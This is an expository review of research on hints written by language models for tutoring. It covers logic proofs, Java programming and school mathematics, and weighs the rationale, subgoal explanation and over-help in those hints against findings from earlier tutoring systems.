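# The teaching quality of hints written by language models: fit, reasons given, and too much help

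## What a good hint does

A hint helps a stuck student move forward while leaving the student something to do. Teachers give hints in conversation, and since the late 1960s researchers have built software that gives them while a student works on an exercise. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of these hints. A good teacher can both solve an exercise and help someone else solve it, but a model can find the solution immediately and still write a hint that ignores what the student has already done, gives no reason for the step it recommends, or does the step for the student. Researchers look for these faults by asking experts and students to rate hints, scoring models on collections of tutoring dialogues, having a model play the student, reading logs of real use, and testing what learners can do afterwards on their own.

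### Steps and hint sequences

A tutoring system is software that follows a student's work on an exercise step by step and offers feedback and hints. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) describes such systems, whatever their subject, as two loops. The outer loop picks the next exercise. The inner loop runs once for each step, meaning any action on the screen that moves the solution forward, such as typing a line of algebra or drawing an arrow in a physics diagram. Andes, a tutor for introductory college physics, turns correct steps green and incorrect ones red. Students who get only this marking often guess repeatedly and then give up, so systems that mark steps commonly also offer next-step hints, which are about the one step the student could take now.

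To give such a hint, the software must first pick a correct step that the student has not already done. If an exercise has several solutions, the instructor may prefer one of them. If the student already has a plan, the hint should fit that plan. This is the hardest condition to meet because the software has to infer the plan from a few lines of work. VanLehn leaves open whether the inference is worth the trouble, since a student who needs a hint may have no plan.

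Most systems then give a short sequence of hints for that step, weakest first. Suppose an Andes student has to draw the acceleration of an elevator that is moving down and slowing. The first hint only points out that the elevator is slowing down. If the student clicks for more, Andes gives the general principle, that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its velocity, and then applies it to this elevator. The last hint is "Draw the acceleration vector straight up." This is called the bottom-out hint, and it states the step or the answer outright. The weak hints leave most of the thinking to the student, and the bottom-out hint keeps students from staying stuck. Some systems vary the starting point, beginning with a stronger hint if weak ones have recently failed the student and with a weaker one if little help was enough. VanLehn traces this policy to studies of effective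 human tutors.

### Where hints come from

At first, experts wrote the hints. They broke the subject into small pieces of knowledge and attached text templates to each, and the software filled the blanks with words from the exercise, such as "the elevator". Responding to a particular mistake took more work, because they had to watch students, find out what caused a common error, and build a way for the software to recognise it. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) gives this extra work as a main reason to look for another method, along with experts' inability to foresee every unusual route a student will take.

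The other method draws on past students' work. The Hint Factory, a program that John Stamper, Tiffany Barnes and colleagues built for logic proofs, turns recordings of earlier attempts into a map. Each state on the map is the set of statements a student had derived at some moment, and each link is a rule that took a student from one state to another. The program then uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions in sequence, to work out from earlier successes which move from each state is best. When a new student asks for help in a state that earlier students reached, the hint is that move. Tithi and colleagues report that the method could supply a correct next-step hint more than 80% of the time across four semesters of proofs. They also report that in a controlled experiment, students with these hints completed significantly more proofs and were less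 likely to drop out of the tutor.

Hints drawn from earlier students' attempts are missing wherever no earlier student has been. These gaps are manageable in logic proofs, but even a simple programming exercise has an enormous number of different solutions, and the recorded attempts cover few of them. Such hints also tend to give the next step without the reason for it. A later version gave students a target several steps ahead. It made students with more prior knowledge more efficient but slightly raised the mental load on weaker ones.

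Language models can write hints without expert-written rules or earlier students' solutions. A model takes the text of the exercise and the student's attempt and writes a hint in ordinary prose, with reasons if asked, so a new course can use it from the first day. But the hint is not guaranteed to follow a route that a student has taken to a solution, and it can be wrong or misleading. The model also has no information about what the student knows unless the designers supply it. Gaps in coverage have largely gone, but Tithi and colleagues raise the open question of whether the hints serve a teaching purpose.

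### How much help to give

The central difficulty for a tutor is deciding when to give information and when to withhold it. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this the assistance dilemma in a 2007 article on experiments with Cognitive Tutors, a family of tutoring systems. According to *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a student given too little help flounders, and a student given too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work.

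The classic account of what a good hint does is scaffolding. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the word for the way an adult helps a small child with a task the child could not manage alone. The adult handles the parts the child can't do, and the child concentrates on the rest. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor who adjusts support to the learner's current state and withdraws it as the learner improves. Help is over-detailed if it stays at full strength as the learner improves, or if it does more of the thinking than the student needs.

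A good hint holds back some help because students learn through productive struggle, which is effort on a task that is hard but within their reach. Tithi and colleagues trace the idea partly to Manu Kapur's article *Productive Failure* (2008). It matters that the task is within reach. Neagu and colleagues point out that withholding help may lead a stuck student to useful work, or may only frustrate the student, who then looks for a way around the tutor.

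Some students ask for help on every step, or click rapidly through the sequence until the bottom-out hint appears. VanLehn calls this help abuse, a term from a 2000 study by Aleven and Koedinger. Other students enter one wrong step after another without ever asking for help, which is called help refusal. Designers have tried deducting points for each request, delaying the bottom-out hint, and offering help unasked after three wrong steps in a row.

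Withholding help is not good in itself. Beginners often learn well from worked examples, which are complete step-by-step solutions that they study instead of producing, and they do so in less time than they would need to solve the same problems unaided. One explanation comes from ACT-R, the theory of skill behind the early cognitive tutors. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Programming Hints* (Marwan, Williams and Price, 2019) summarises ACT-R's position that an unsuccessful search for the answer is unlikely to teach anything, so a learner loses little when a hint ends it. A beginner who doesn't know the relevant rule cannot struggle towards it productively.

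A student who skips to the bottom-out hint may be doing something sensible. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argue that some students click past the abstract hints because they want a concrete solution to study. Their model uses response times in the system's logs to separate good use of bottom-out hints from bad, and it predicted learning. VanLehn similarly suggests giving only the bottom-out hint and then requiring the student to explain why the step is correct. He adds that when a step draws on several pieces of knowledge, a long hint sequence may be worse than none.

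Showing the solution can also fail badly. VanLehn et al. (2007) recount a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on demonstrating the whole assembly and asking the child to repeat it, and the researchers called the result "disastrous". Like readers of worked examples, these children were given a complete solution. Whether a solution helps probably depends on whether the learner copies it or works out why each step is there. If so, the amount of information in a hint is a poor measure of its quality, and trials comparing tutors that withhold information with tutors that give it also have to look at what the students did.

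### Why a hint needs a reason

The rationale is the part of a hint that explains why the step is worth taking. Scoring rubrics usually call it "justification". A bare bottom-out hint has no rationale, and neither do most hints that software derives from past solutions.

Marwan, Lytle and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Adding Textual Explanations to Next-step Hints*, tested the effect of explaining hints to beginners. They used iSnap, a programming environment in which students snap blocks of code together and each hint shows one block to add. The researchers added short explanations to some hints. For the "pen down" block, students read where to find it, what it does (the moving figure leaves a trail), and that it has to come before the drawing starts. The researchers recruited people with no programming experience through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid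 tasks. Each person had fifteen minutes to write a program that draws a polygon, and a hint appeared every two minutes. Of the 88 learners in the analysis, 48 got hints with explanations and 40 got the same kind of hints without them.

Learners whose hints came with explanations rated the hints significantly more useful, more relevant and easier to interpret. They completed an average of 2.31 of four objectives, compared with 2.15 for the other learners, and slightly fewer on a second task, but neither difference was significant. About half the learners also had to explain each hint in their own words. Among these, learners who had read explanations connected the hint to their own code 52% of the time, compared with 22% for the rest. This difference is hard to interpret because the explanation was still on the screen while they wrote.

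So a reason made the hint easier to understand but, on this evidence, did not make the student better at the task. Research on self-explanation may explain why. Students who explain a solution to themselves while studying it tend to learn more, and Aleven and Koedinger argued that students who receive hints rarely do this unprompted. In the other 2019 experiment, Marwan, Williams and Price therefore added a prompt, such as "Why do you think the system recommended this hint?", which the learner had to answer before closing the hint.

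That experiment had 201 learners in three groups: no hints, hints with explanations, and hints with explanations and a prompt. Both kinds of hint raised performance while they were available. Learners then did a second, similar task without hints. On the two objectives that repeated the first task, 41.2% of the learners who had never had hints completed both, compared with 49.3% of those who had read explanations and 67.7% of those who had also answered prompts. Only the group with prompts differed significantly from the others. Learners in that group had kept each hint open longer than those given explanations alone, typically 27 seconds against 16, and had asked for fewer hints.

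This result is tentative because the groups did not differ significantly on the four objectives of the second task taken together (p = 0.06), and the researchers turned to the two repeated objectives only after that comparison. No group got code hints without an explanation, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. Still, the two studies are compatible. A rationale makes a hint understandable, and learners seem to retain more of the hint when they have to explain the reason in their own words.

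### One proof, five hints

A small logic proof shows how these parts of a hint come apart. It appears in Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, who drew their student work from the logs of a university logic tutor. The symbol → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The student starts from three premises:

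- F → (G ∧ ¬H)
- I ∧ F
- H ∨ J

The goal is J ∨ K. Five steps are enough:

1. F, from I ∧ F. If both parts of an "and" are true, each is true. Logicians call this simplification.
2. G ∧ ¬H, from F → (G ∧ ¬H) and F. The condition holds, so the consequence does too (modus ponens).
3. ¬H, from G ∧ ¬H, by simplification again.
4. J, from H ∨ J and ¬H. One of the two is true and it isn't H (disjunctive syllogism).
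5. J ∨ K, from J. If J is true, then "J or anything" is true (addition).

The letter K appears in none of the premises, and a beginner can waste a lot of time looking for it. The key is to see that J alone is enough, and that J follows from H ∨ J once H is ruled out.

Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues score a hint's rationale separately from its subgoal explanation, which shows how the step fits into the larger plan without giving the whole solution. The table below lists five possible hints for a student who has written nothing yet, from least to most detailed.

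| Hint | Rationale | Subgoal explanation | What is left to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What would give you J?" | No | No | Every step and nearly all of the plan |
| "Try to rule out H. Then H ∨ J leaves you with J, and J is enough for J ∨ K." | No, since it names no next step | Yes | Finding a way to ¬H, and writing every step |
| "You need F now, because F is the condition in F → (G ∧ ¬H)." | Yes | No | Finding F inside I ∧ F, choosing the rule, and the later steps |
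| "Apply simplification to I ∧ F to get F." | No | No | Nothing on this step; four steps remain |
| "I ∧ F gives F. F and the first premise give G ∧ ¬H. That gives ¬H. ¬H and H ∨ J give J. J gives J ∨ K." | No | No | Nothing |

The hints get more detailed down the table, but only the ones in the middle include an explanation. The two most detailed hints have none, though they could be worded to include one. For example, "Apply simplification to I ∧ F to get F, which you need for the first premise" is still a bottom-out hint, and it gives a reason.

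By the usual standard, a hint does the student's work when it says to apply simplification, which takes over one step, or gives the full proof, which takes over all five. For some students an earlier hint already does the work, because the individual steps here are routine and the plan is the hard part. A student who could easily simplify I ∧ F loses very little when a hint does it, but loses most of the exercise on reading that ruling out H is the way to J. Another student may have the plan but have forgotten the rule, and the bottom-out hint takes away the only thing that student had left to learn. Answer leakage is over-detailed help in which the tutor discloses the answer or the deciding step, and in this proof the deciding step is arguably the plan. A check that looks only for J ∨ K would miss a hint that gives away the plan.

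A hint should also fit the work the student has already done. The student in the logs had rewritten the first premise as ¬F ∨ (G ∧ ¬H), which is valid but unnecessary. F is still a good next step, because it rules out ¬F and leaves G ∧ ¬H. But if the reason given for F mentions only the original premise, it ignores the line the student just wrote, and the student may well conclude that the line was a mistake. The tutor's own template hint avoids this problem because it gives no reason, only an instruction to click I ∧ F and then the simplification rule. The language model's hint names the same step and adds an explanation.

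### Why chat models lean towards telling

In a tutoring system, the designer fixes the order of the hints and the student has to click through them. A chat model has no such sequence unless someone builds one. Neagu and colleagues write that, by default, a language model will typically give the answer immediately. A student who pastes in this exercise and asks for help can expect something close to the last row of the table.

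Macina and colleagues give two reasons, both to do with how developers train these models. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, much of it questions followed by their answers. Developers then tune the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies, a reward model learns their preferences, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. The reward usually goes to one reply at a time and favours replies that help immediately. "What would give you J?" helps only if the student thinks about it, answers, and gets to ¬H three messages later. Next to a clean five-line proof it looks like a refusal to help, so training makes it less likely.

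The explanation is inferred from how training works, and neither paper measures how much each cause contributes. It does fit the behaviour Macina and colleagues still describe in 2026, where models hand over homework solutions, give students more support than they need and rarely press for rigour.

Students also push the model toward giving too much help. Neagu and colleagues borrow Sharon Nelson-Le Gall's 1981 distinction between instrumental help-seeking, which is asking for just enough help to stay in control of the task, and executive help-seeking, which is asking someone else to do it. Students risk seeming rude if they brush aside a human tutor's question, but not if they brush aside a chatbot's, and training a model to be helpful encourages it to go along.

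## Expert ratings of hints for logic proofs

The J ∨ K proof comes from a study that measured solving and hinting separately. In 2025 Tithi and colleagues at North Carolina State University had four language models write complete logic proofs, then had the most accurate model write hints for students who were partway through a proof. Both parts used the same kind of problem, tutoring system and model, so it is fairly easy to see how far skill at solving carries over to hinting. Logic also suits the comparison because software can check whether a step is valid, so people only need to judge the explanation.

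### Writing whole proofs

The problems came from two collections. One has 310 arguments that other researchers had translated from English into symbols. The other has 48 teaching problems from the group's own logic tutor, which typically take 12 to 15 steps to prove. A model received the premises and the conclusion and had to write out every step, with the rule and the statements the rule applied to. The tutor's built-in checker then marked the proof.

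The four models were Llama-3-70B, Gemini-Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and each worked under six kinds of prompt. The plainest, called zero-shot, gave instructions alone. The other five added a few solved examples:

- Chain-of-thought examples spelled out the reasoning between steps.
- Plan-and-solve examples broke the proof into subgoals and dealt with them one at a time.
- Dual chain-of-thought examples tried both direct and indirect proofs, so that one route could check the other.
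- A bidirectional version also worked backwards from the conclusion.
- Tree-of-thoughts examples showed three imaginary experts who debated each step, admitted mistakes and dropped lines of reasoning that failed.

The table gives the percentage of steps that were correct with no examples and with whichever prompt suited the model best.

| Model | Tutor problems, no examples | Tutor problems, best prompt | Translated problems, no examples | Translated problems, best prompt |
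|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 24.4 | 65.7 | 34.1 | 64.6 |
| Gemini-Pro | 37.7 | 59.0 | 40.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7 | 85.0 | 72.2 | 86.7 |

DeepSeek-V3 reached 85.0% and 86.7% with the three-expert prompt. Solved examples made a large difference to every model, but the more elaborate prompts added little. With plain chain-of-thought examples, DeepSeek-V3 reached 83.7% and 84.4%, and these examples worked best for the other three models on the tutor's problems. Tithi and colleagues reported 84.4% as their main result in May 2025 and changed it to 86.7% in their November revision, so both figures are in circulation.

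These percentages count individual steps, but a proof is correct only if every step is. If errors fell at random, a model that got 85% of steps right would complete a 12-step proof without a mistake about one time in seven. Errors probably cluster in the harder problems, so the real share of error-free proofs is probably higher, though still well below 85%.

Most of the rules DeepSeek-V3 handled poorly involve negation. Averaged over the prompts with examples, it was right 99% of the time on commutation (swapping the two sides of an "or") and 95% on addition, but only 69% on double negation and 64% on the contrapositive, which turns "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". Its wrong steps also started from statements about one and a half times as long as its correct steps did. Tithi and colleagues point out that people, too, are slower and make more mistakes with negated statements. If that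 holds for students using the tutor, the model was least reliable on the rules where they most often need a hint.

### Hints for half-finished proofs

A hint has to start from a student's unfinished work, including any detours, so Tithi and colleagues took realistic cases from the homework logs of 30 randomly chosen computer science students from autumn 2024. Each student worked through 18 problems in the logic tutor. A program converted the tutor's diagrams into numbered lists of statements, one list for each point a student had reached, which gave 1,050 different problem states.

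DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a hint for each state. The researchers used the chain-of-thought prompt because the longer prompts were hard to adapt to hints. They told the model to write a full derivation, then a one-line hint for the next step, then a conceptual explanation of the hint.

A modified version of the tutor's checker rejected a hint on any of three grounds. For the student in the J ∨ K example, who has the three premises and the rewritten line ¬F ∨ (G ∧ ¬H), they would work like this:

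- **The step is logically wrong.** An example is a hint to derive K from H ∨ J.
- **The student already has the statement.** A hint to derive ¬F ∨ (G ∧ ¬H) would fail here.
- **The step depends on something the student has not derived yet.** The student cannot get J from H ∨ J and ¬H while ¬H is still missing.

The checker passed 75% of the hints overall, but the rate fell from 87.9% at the first of the tutor's five training levels to 63.2% as the problems got harder. Tithi and colleagues suggest that the rate probably fell because harder problems call for more rules and allow more routes to the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 produced an average of 4.5 different hints per problem, compared with 3.0 for the tutor's own method. This variety grew at the same levels where accuracy fell, so it may not reflect better adaptation to individual students.

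With the same style of prompt, the model got 83.7% of steps right when it wrote the tutor's proofs from the beginning, so the overall drop to 75% for hints is moderate. The drop was much sharper for some rules. Addition, for example, was among the model's best rules in whole proofs but among its worst in hints. Tithi and colleagues note that addition brings a new letter into the proof, such as K in J ∨ K. It may also matter that addition often comes last, because the checker would reject a hint to use it before the student has the statement it depends on.

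A hint can pass the checker without being useful, because its step only has to be valid, new and available. A hint to derive I from I ∧ F would pass, though I appears nowhere else in the problem and the student would gain nothing from it. A student stuck in this tutor mostly lacks direction. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (2021) describes the group's tutor, Deep Thought, which checks every step as the student works. A finished proof therefore can't be wrong, though it can be longer than an expert's. During training, the tutor also colours statements according to how often past students needed them in correct solutions. Tithi and colleagues observed that the model's hints sometimes built on redundant statements and failed to bring the student back to the best route, but they did not count how often this happened.

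Some rejected hints, however, might have been useful. A human tutor might well say "you can get J once you have ¬H", but the checker counts this as a mistake because the step to J isn't available yet. The 75% therefore measures whether the suggested steps could be taken immediately, and is only a rough guide to whether they would help.

Tithi and colleagues concluded that this accuracy was too low for a working tutor, because a single bad hint can damage a student's trust and discourage the student from asking again. The Hint Factory gave no hint where it had no data, but a language model gives one anyway, right or wrong. In logic, bad hints are easier to fix than bad explanations, because the checker that found the bad hints could also block them, while no such checker exists for the explanations. The researchers recommend a combined system that would block bad hints this way.

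### Four criteria and two raters

Two experts, each with two to four years of experience as teaching assistants and researchers in logic and tutoring systems, rated the explanations. Two domain experts adapted the rubric, in consultation with a course instructor, from one that Roest, Keuning and Jeuring had made for programming hints. It scores four criteria from 1 to 4, with 4 the best. "Justification" is the rationale and "subgoaling" is the subgoal explanation.

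| Criterion | What the experts judged | Mean score | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the hint follows the tutor's rules and fits the student's current proof | 3.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Clarity | Whether the writing is clear, without irrelevant or excessive detail | 3.09 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Justification | Whether the hint gives a reason for suggesting this step | 2.24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
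| Subgoaling | Whether it explains how the step will help with other statements, without giving away the full solution | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The last two columns show how well the experts agreed. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is high if both experts put the hints in the same order from worst to best. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises a large disagreement much more than a small one. A value of 1 is perfect on either measure. The experts agreed least on subgoaling, but even there agreement was strong, so the low scores can't be explained by one expert marking harshly.

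The paper reports two sample sizes, 240 explanations in the text and 210 in the caption of the results table. The researchers planned to rate 20% of 1,050 hints, which would be 210. The difference is too small to affect how the means should be read.

The scale starts at 1, so the two lowest means are worse than they look. A subgoaling score of 1.66 is only about a fifth of the way up the scale, and at least a third of the ratings must have been 1, the lowest score. Most of the explanations told students clearly what to do and gave some reason for it, but said very little about where it would lead. A language model that applied the same rubric gave higher scores than the experts for both justification and subgoaling.

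The consistency score of 3.90 out of 4 is harder to believe. Consistency covers whether a hint fits the student's current proof, and the checker had rejected a quarter of all hints as wrong, redundant or premature. If a quarter of the rated sample had also failed, the mean would be only 3.75 even if every sound hint scored 4 and every failed hint scored 3. So either the sample contained few rejected hints or the experts gave most of them full marks for consistency. The paper describes the sample only as a fifth of the generated hints, so we can't tell which. Either way, the 3.90 is weak evidence that the hints fitted the students' work, and the checker's 75% pass rate is a better guide.

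Tithi and colleagues connect the thin reasons given for the hints to the criticism of language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that reproduce surface patterns without any intention to teach. Their experiment can't test that idea, and the prompt offers a simpler explanation. In the outline the researchers published, it included an instruction to explain the hint conceptually, but none to explain where the step fits in the plan. The plan-and-solve prompt, which does break a proof into subgoals, was used only in the proof-writing trial. However, the hint prompt did require a complete derivation first, so the model had normally already written out the plan that its explanation omitted. Testing a second hint prompt with a direct request for a subgoal explanation would have shown which account is right. The scores are for one model with one prompt, so they don't establish a fixed limit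 on what language models can explain.

A score of 2.24 for justification probably means that many students would follow the hint without knowing why. No students took part in the rating, so the scores also don't measure how much the missing reasons matter for learning. The iSnap experiment gives some indication, since explanations there made hints clearer but did not significantly raise performance.

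### The hint for J ∨ K

Tithi and colleagues print one hint in full, for a student who has rewritten the first premise as ¬F ∨ (G ∧ ¬H). The hint is "Derive F using Simp on line 2", where "Simp" is simplification and line 2 is I ∧ F. According to the explanation, F is important for simplifying other statements, and with it the student can simplify line 4, the rewritten premise, and move closer to the conclusion.

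The step itself is right, but the explanation has two weaknesses.

The hint sends the student through line 4, which the proof does not need. Modus ponens gives G ∧ ¬H in one step from F and the original premise, F → (G ∧ ¬H). Getting there from line 4 takes two steps. The tutor's disjunctive syllogism rule requires the negation of the side of the "or" being removed. That side is ¬F here, so the student would first have to turn F into ¬¬F by double negation. Both rules are harder than modus ponens, at least for DeepSeek-V3, which got modus ponens right 89% of the time, disjunctive syllogism 78% and double negation 69%. A beginner who follows the hint may well get stuck at line 4, wondering why disjunctive syllogism doesn't work with F.

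The model's explanation does take account of the line the student had just written. The best response would deal with both lines, for example by telling the student that line 4 is correct but means the same as line 1, which is easier to use.

The other weakness is that "closer to the conclusion" could be said of any step in any proof. The explanation doesn't mention that the student needs ¬H, which turns H ∨ J into J. A student who reads it will have F but still won't know how to get to J. By the rubric's definitions, the hint deserves some credit for justification, since it gives a use for F, and almost none for subgoaling. The experts' average ratings roughly follow this pattern.

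The language model's hint is better than the tutor's template hint, even though the reason it gives points the wrong way. The template hint gives away the step just as completely and gives no reason.

A repaired version could read, "Derive F from line 2. F is the condition in line 1, so it gives you G ∧ ¬H. You want ¬H because it rules out H in line 3 and leaves J." This hint is correct and clear, justifies the step, and explains the plan, so it could score 4 on every criterion. But a student who was stuck on the plan would have only the final addition left to work out. The question "What would you need to know about H to get J from line 3?" might be the best hint for that student, though it would score badly on justification because it suggests no step to justify.

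The rubric has no separate score for giving too much help. The clarity criterion counts against excessive detail, but a short hint can still give away a lot, and the subgoaling criterion rules out only the full solution. The prompt also required the model to state the next step, so every hint was close to a bottom-out hint by design, and the study cannot show how much the model would have told students if left to choose. The experts' ratings are good evidence that the reasons given in the hints were weak, but they don't measure whether the hints gave too much help.

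### What has changed since

The accuracy figures are out of date, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the other two models date from 2024 or earlier and current models are far better at multi-step reasoning. Stronger systems were available even at the time. Tithi and colleagues left out reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they needed too much computing power to be practical in a classroom.

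The same group has since tested reasoning models on logic proofs, and these models still had difficulty choosing a good step. Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Verification Hurts* that models playing the student chose a next step on a shortest route in only 18% to 56% of 516 real proof states on their first try. This test is stricter than the 2025 checker's, so the percentages are not comparable with the earlier 75%.

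The experts' judgement of the explanations is harder to update. Tithi and colleagues repeated it in their 2026 chapter, writing that language models had struggled with justification and had failed to guide students towards optimal solutions, but added no new ratings. The group's newer rubrics measure other things. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026), two raters scored feedback on logic steps for correctness, how precisely it identified the student's error, how much of the solution it revealed, and whether the student could act on it. The 2025 rubric had no score for revealing the solution, but the new one leaves out justification and subgoaling. The models were again from 2024 and 2025.

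As a result, the group has never rated both the reasons in a hint and how much it gives away on the same set of hints, although the repaired J ∨ K hint suggests that improving one can easily worsen the other. The group's latest ratings of rationale and subgoal explanation are still the 2025 scores of 2.24 and 1.66, which are for a model that newer ones have long surpassed at solving the proofs.

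## Expert and student ratings of hints for programming, science and mathematics

The experts who rated the logic hints found that they gave clear instructions but explained the reasons for them poorly. However, these experts rated hints from only one model and one prompt. Raters in programming and mathematics have mostly given models' hints higher ratings. Some of the difference comes from better prompts, and some from which qualities the raters scored.

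### Ranking hints instead of scoring them

Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024), in *Howzat?*, took four pieces of unfinished Java code from Blackbox, an archive of real programming sessions. Each came from a beginner who had stopped making progress. Each piece received 25 hints. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Mixtral-8x7B) wrote one under each of five prompts, and five of the researchers, all experienced teachers, wrote one each. Neither the models nor the people had the text of the exercise, so they had to infer the student's goal from the code.

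The researchers recruited 44 Java educators to judge the hints without knowing who or what had written them. The published rankings use judgments from 35 of them, because three did not finish and six worked on code that too few others had judged.

Each educator saw hints in pairs and picked the better one, making about 31 comparisons. This method is called comparative judgement. People are more consistent when choosing between two things than when giving marks out of ten, where one marker's six may be another's eight. Software turns the choices into a ranking and reduces the work by concentrating on close contests. The educators agreed well on three of the four pieces of code and less well on the fourth. The ranking only shows how the hints compare with each other, so the researchers also asked whether they were better than no hint, and the educators generally thought that most were.

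GPT-4's hints had the highest average rank, followed by those of the human experts and then those of the other three models. The best prompt had the model first say what task the student seemed to be attempting, then use that answer to write a hint. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model, and GPT-4 did poorly with one of the five prompts. Each pairing of a model with a prompt produced only four hints, so GPT-4's lead over the human experts is suggestive, and the exact order of the pairings is not reliable.

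One student wrote a function to check whether a word reads the same backwards. The loop ran only while its counter equalled zero, so for most words it never started. The code also compared two strings with `==`, which in Java checks whether they are the same object in memory, not whether they contain the same letters. In the top-ranked hint, GPT-4 asked whether the loop condition was what the student intended, explained what `==` compares, and suggested finding another method. In the bottom-ranked hint, GPT-3.5 gave both corrections outright and added advice on building strings more efficiently.

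Across all 100 hints, giving exact instructions for the fix had almost no effect on a hint's rank, even though this example suggests that the judges marked down hints that did the student's work. Of the 35 educators who completed a survey, 19 said that a hint should not contain the exact solution. The researchers tagged each hint for its features and used a random forest, a statistical method that averages hundreds of decision trees, to find which features predicted its rank. Explaining the general rule behind the fix, which is one kind of rationale, also had almost no effect. Comments on the student's own code that went beyond the fix raised a hint by about two places, and suggesting a different approach to the problem lowered it by about two.

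Length and reading level had far more influence than any of these. That may partly reflect how the judges worked. They took about 46 seconds to choose between two hints totalling 500 words, which would take about two minutes to read at normal speed. They may not have needed to read every word, since they saw some hints several times and an experienced teacher can reject an overlong hint without finishing it. But a skimming reader notices length and difficult vocabulary first and takes longer to spot a missing reason. More than half the hints also had the same combination of teaching features, which left little variation to analyse.

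### How long a hint should be

Hints of 80 to 160 words ranked four or five places above shorter and longer ones in the Java study, and very short hints did especially badly. *WikiHint* (Mozafari, Gerhold and Jatowt, 2025) seems to have found the opposite. The researchers paid crowdworkers to write five one-sentence hints for each of 1,000 factual questions and to rank their own hints by how much they helped someone find the answer. Higher-ranked hints were shorter, and the researchers concluded that shorter hints are more helpful.

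The top-ranked hints averaged 16.99 words and the bottom-ranked hints 18.3. All the hints were one sentence long, so this gap of about one word doesn't show whether 100 words are better than 20. The tasks also differ, because a short clue may be enough to help someone recall one fact, such as a film's director, while a beginner with a broken loop needs to know which line is wrong and what it actually does, which usually takes several sentences.

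The two groups of judges also meant different things by a good hint. In WikiHint, the top-ranked hints tended to rule out the most wrong answers, so the ranking favors hints closer to the answer. The researchers rejected hints that contained the answer, but a hint that leaves only one possibility still comes close to leaking it. Ranking hints this way makes sense for a quiz, but much less for a student who is supposed to do the reasoning.

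A length of 80 to 160 words is a reasonable guide for a written hint about a beginner's program when the student can't reply with a question. It shouldn't be applied to other tasks without a new test, particularly since the Java study didn't vary the length of a hint while keeping its content the same.

### Mathematics: models close to expert tutors

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, found no link between a reply's length and its quality. They compared replies to 296 tutoring conversations in which a school student had made a mistake. Seven language models and an expert tutor had replied to every conversation, and a novice tutor to 76. Human annotators had marked each reply on whether it identified the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance, and made clear what to do next. A reply earned two points for each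 criterion it fully met and one for each it partly met.

The experts scored well above the novices, and the larger models averaged close to the experts. Phi-3, a small model, scored about as low as the novices, though Mistral 7B, also small, did consistently well. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, like the model in the logic study, so these results count against any general claim that language models of that period explained badly.

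In mathematics, GPT-4 was good at diagnosing the mistake and giving guidance but weaker at making the next action clear, which is where the expert tutors had their biggest advantage. The logic hints had the reverse pattern, perhaps because their prompt required a next step, while the mathematics tutors were responding to an error. Which quality is missing may depend as much on what the model is asked to do as on the model.

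None of the four criteria covers whether the reply leaves the student any work to do. A reply that named the mistake, explained it and wrote out the corrected calculation could score close to the maximum. "Close to expert quality" therefore means that the models could diagnose and explain mistakes, not that they avoided giving too much help.

The models pressed students to explain their reasoning less often than the expert tutors did, and replies that pressed for reasoning scored higher. One human tutor in the collection replied only, "Why are you adding 10mph?", which left all the work to the student. The models' replies were longer, harder to read and more polite, and more polite replies scored slightly lower. Similarly, 11 of the 35 Java educators disliked hints that overdid the praise. However, the comparisons of style between models and tutors rely on automatic classifiers, and the one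 that detected whether a tutor pressed for an accurate answer did only a little better than chance when the researchers checked it against human labels.

### Hints too vague to use

Designers often restrict a model to general advice in words to avoid revealing too much of the solution. In *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024) tested what happens when beginners get such advice and can then ask for more. Their tool produced four hints for each request, which the student clicked through from the most general to the most specific. Twelve students who had taken only an introductory course used it for half an hour on three Python exercises while thinking aloud. The examples in the table come from an exercise about finding the best-selling flavour in an ice-cream shop. The last column gives the share of hints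 that the experts considered a suitable next step.

| Level | What the student sees | Example | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Where to focus | Now loop over each line of the data | 88% |
| Instrumental | What to do next, in words | You are printing each row; count the flavours in a dictionary instead | 84% |
| Worked example | Code for a similar step in another setting | Code that counts the genres in a bookshop | 75% |
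| Bottom-out | The code for this step | Code that counts the flavours | 79% |

The experts approved of worked examples least often, partly because the code sometimes covered more than one step. Yet worked examples helped students most. In 35 of the 59 cases with suitable hints, students corrected their code after reaching the worked example, and in another five they did so after the bottom-out hint. Students always read the two hints in words first, so the corrections can't be attributed to the worked example alone.

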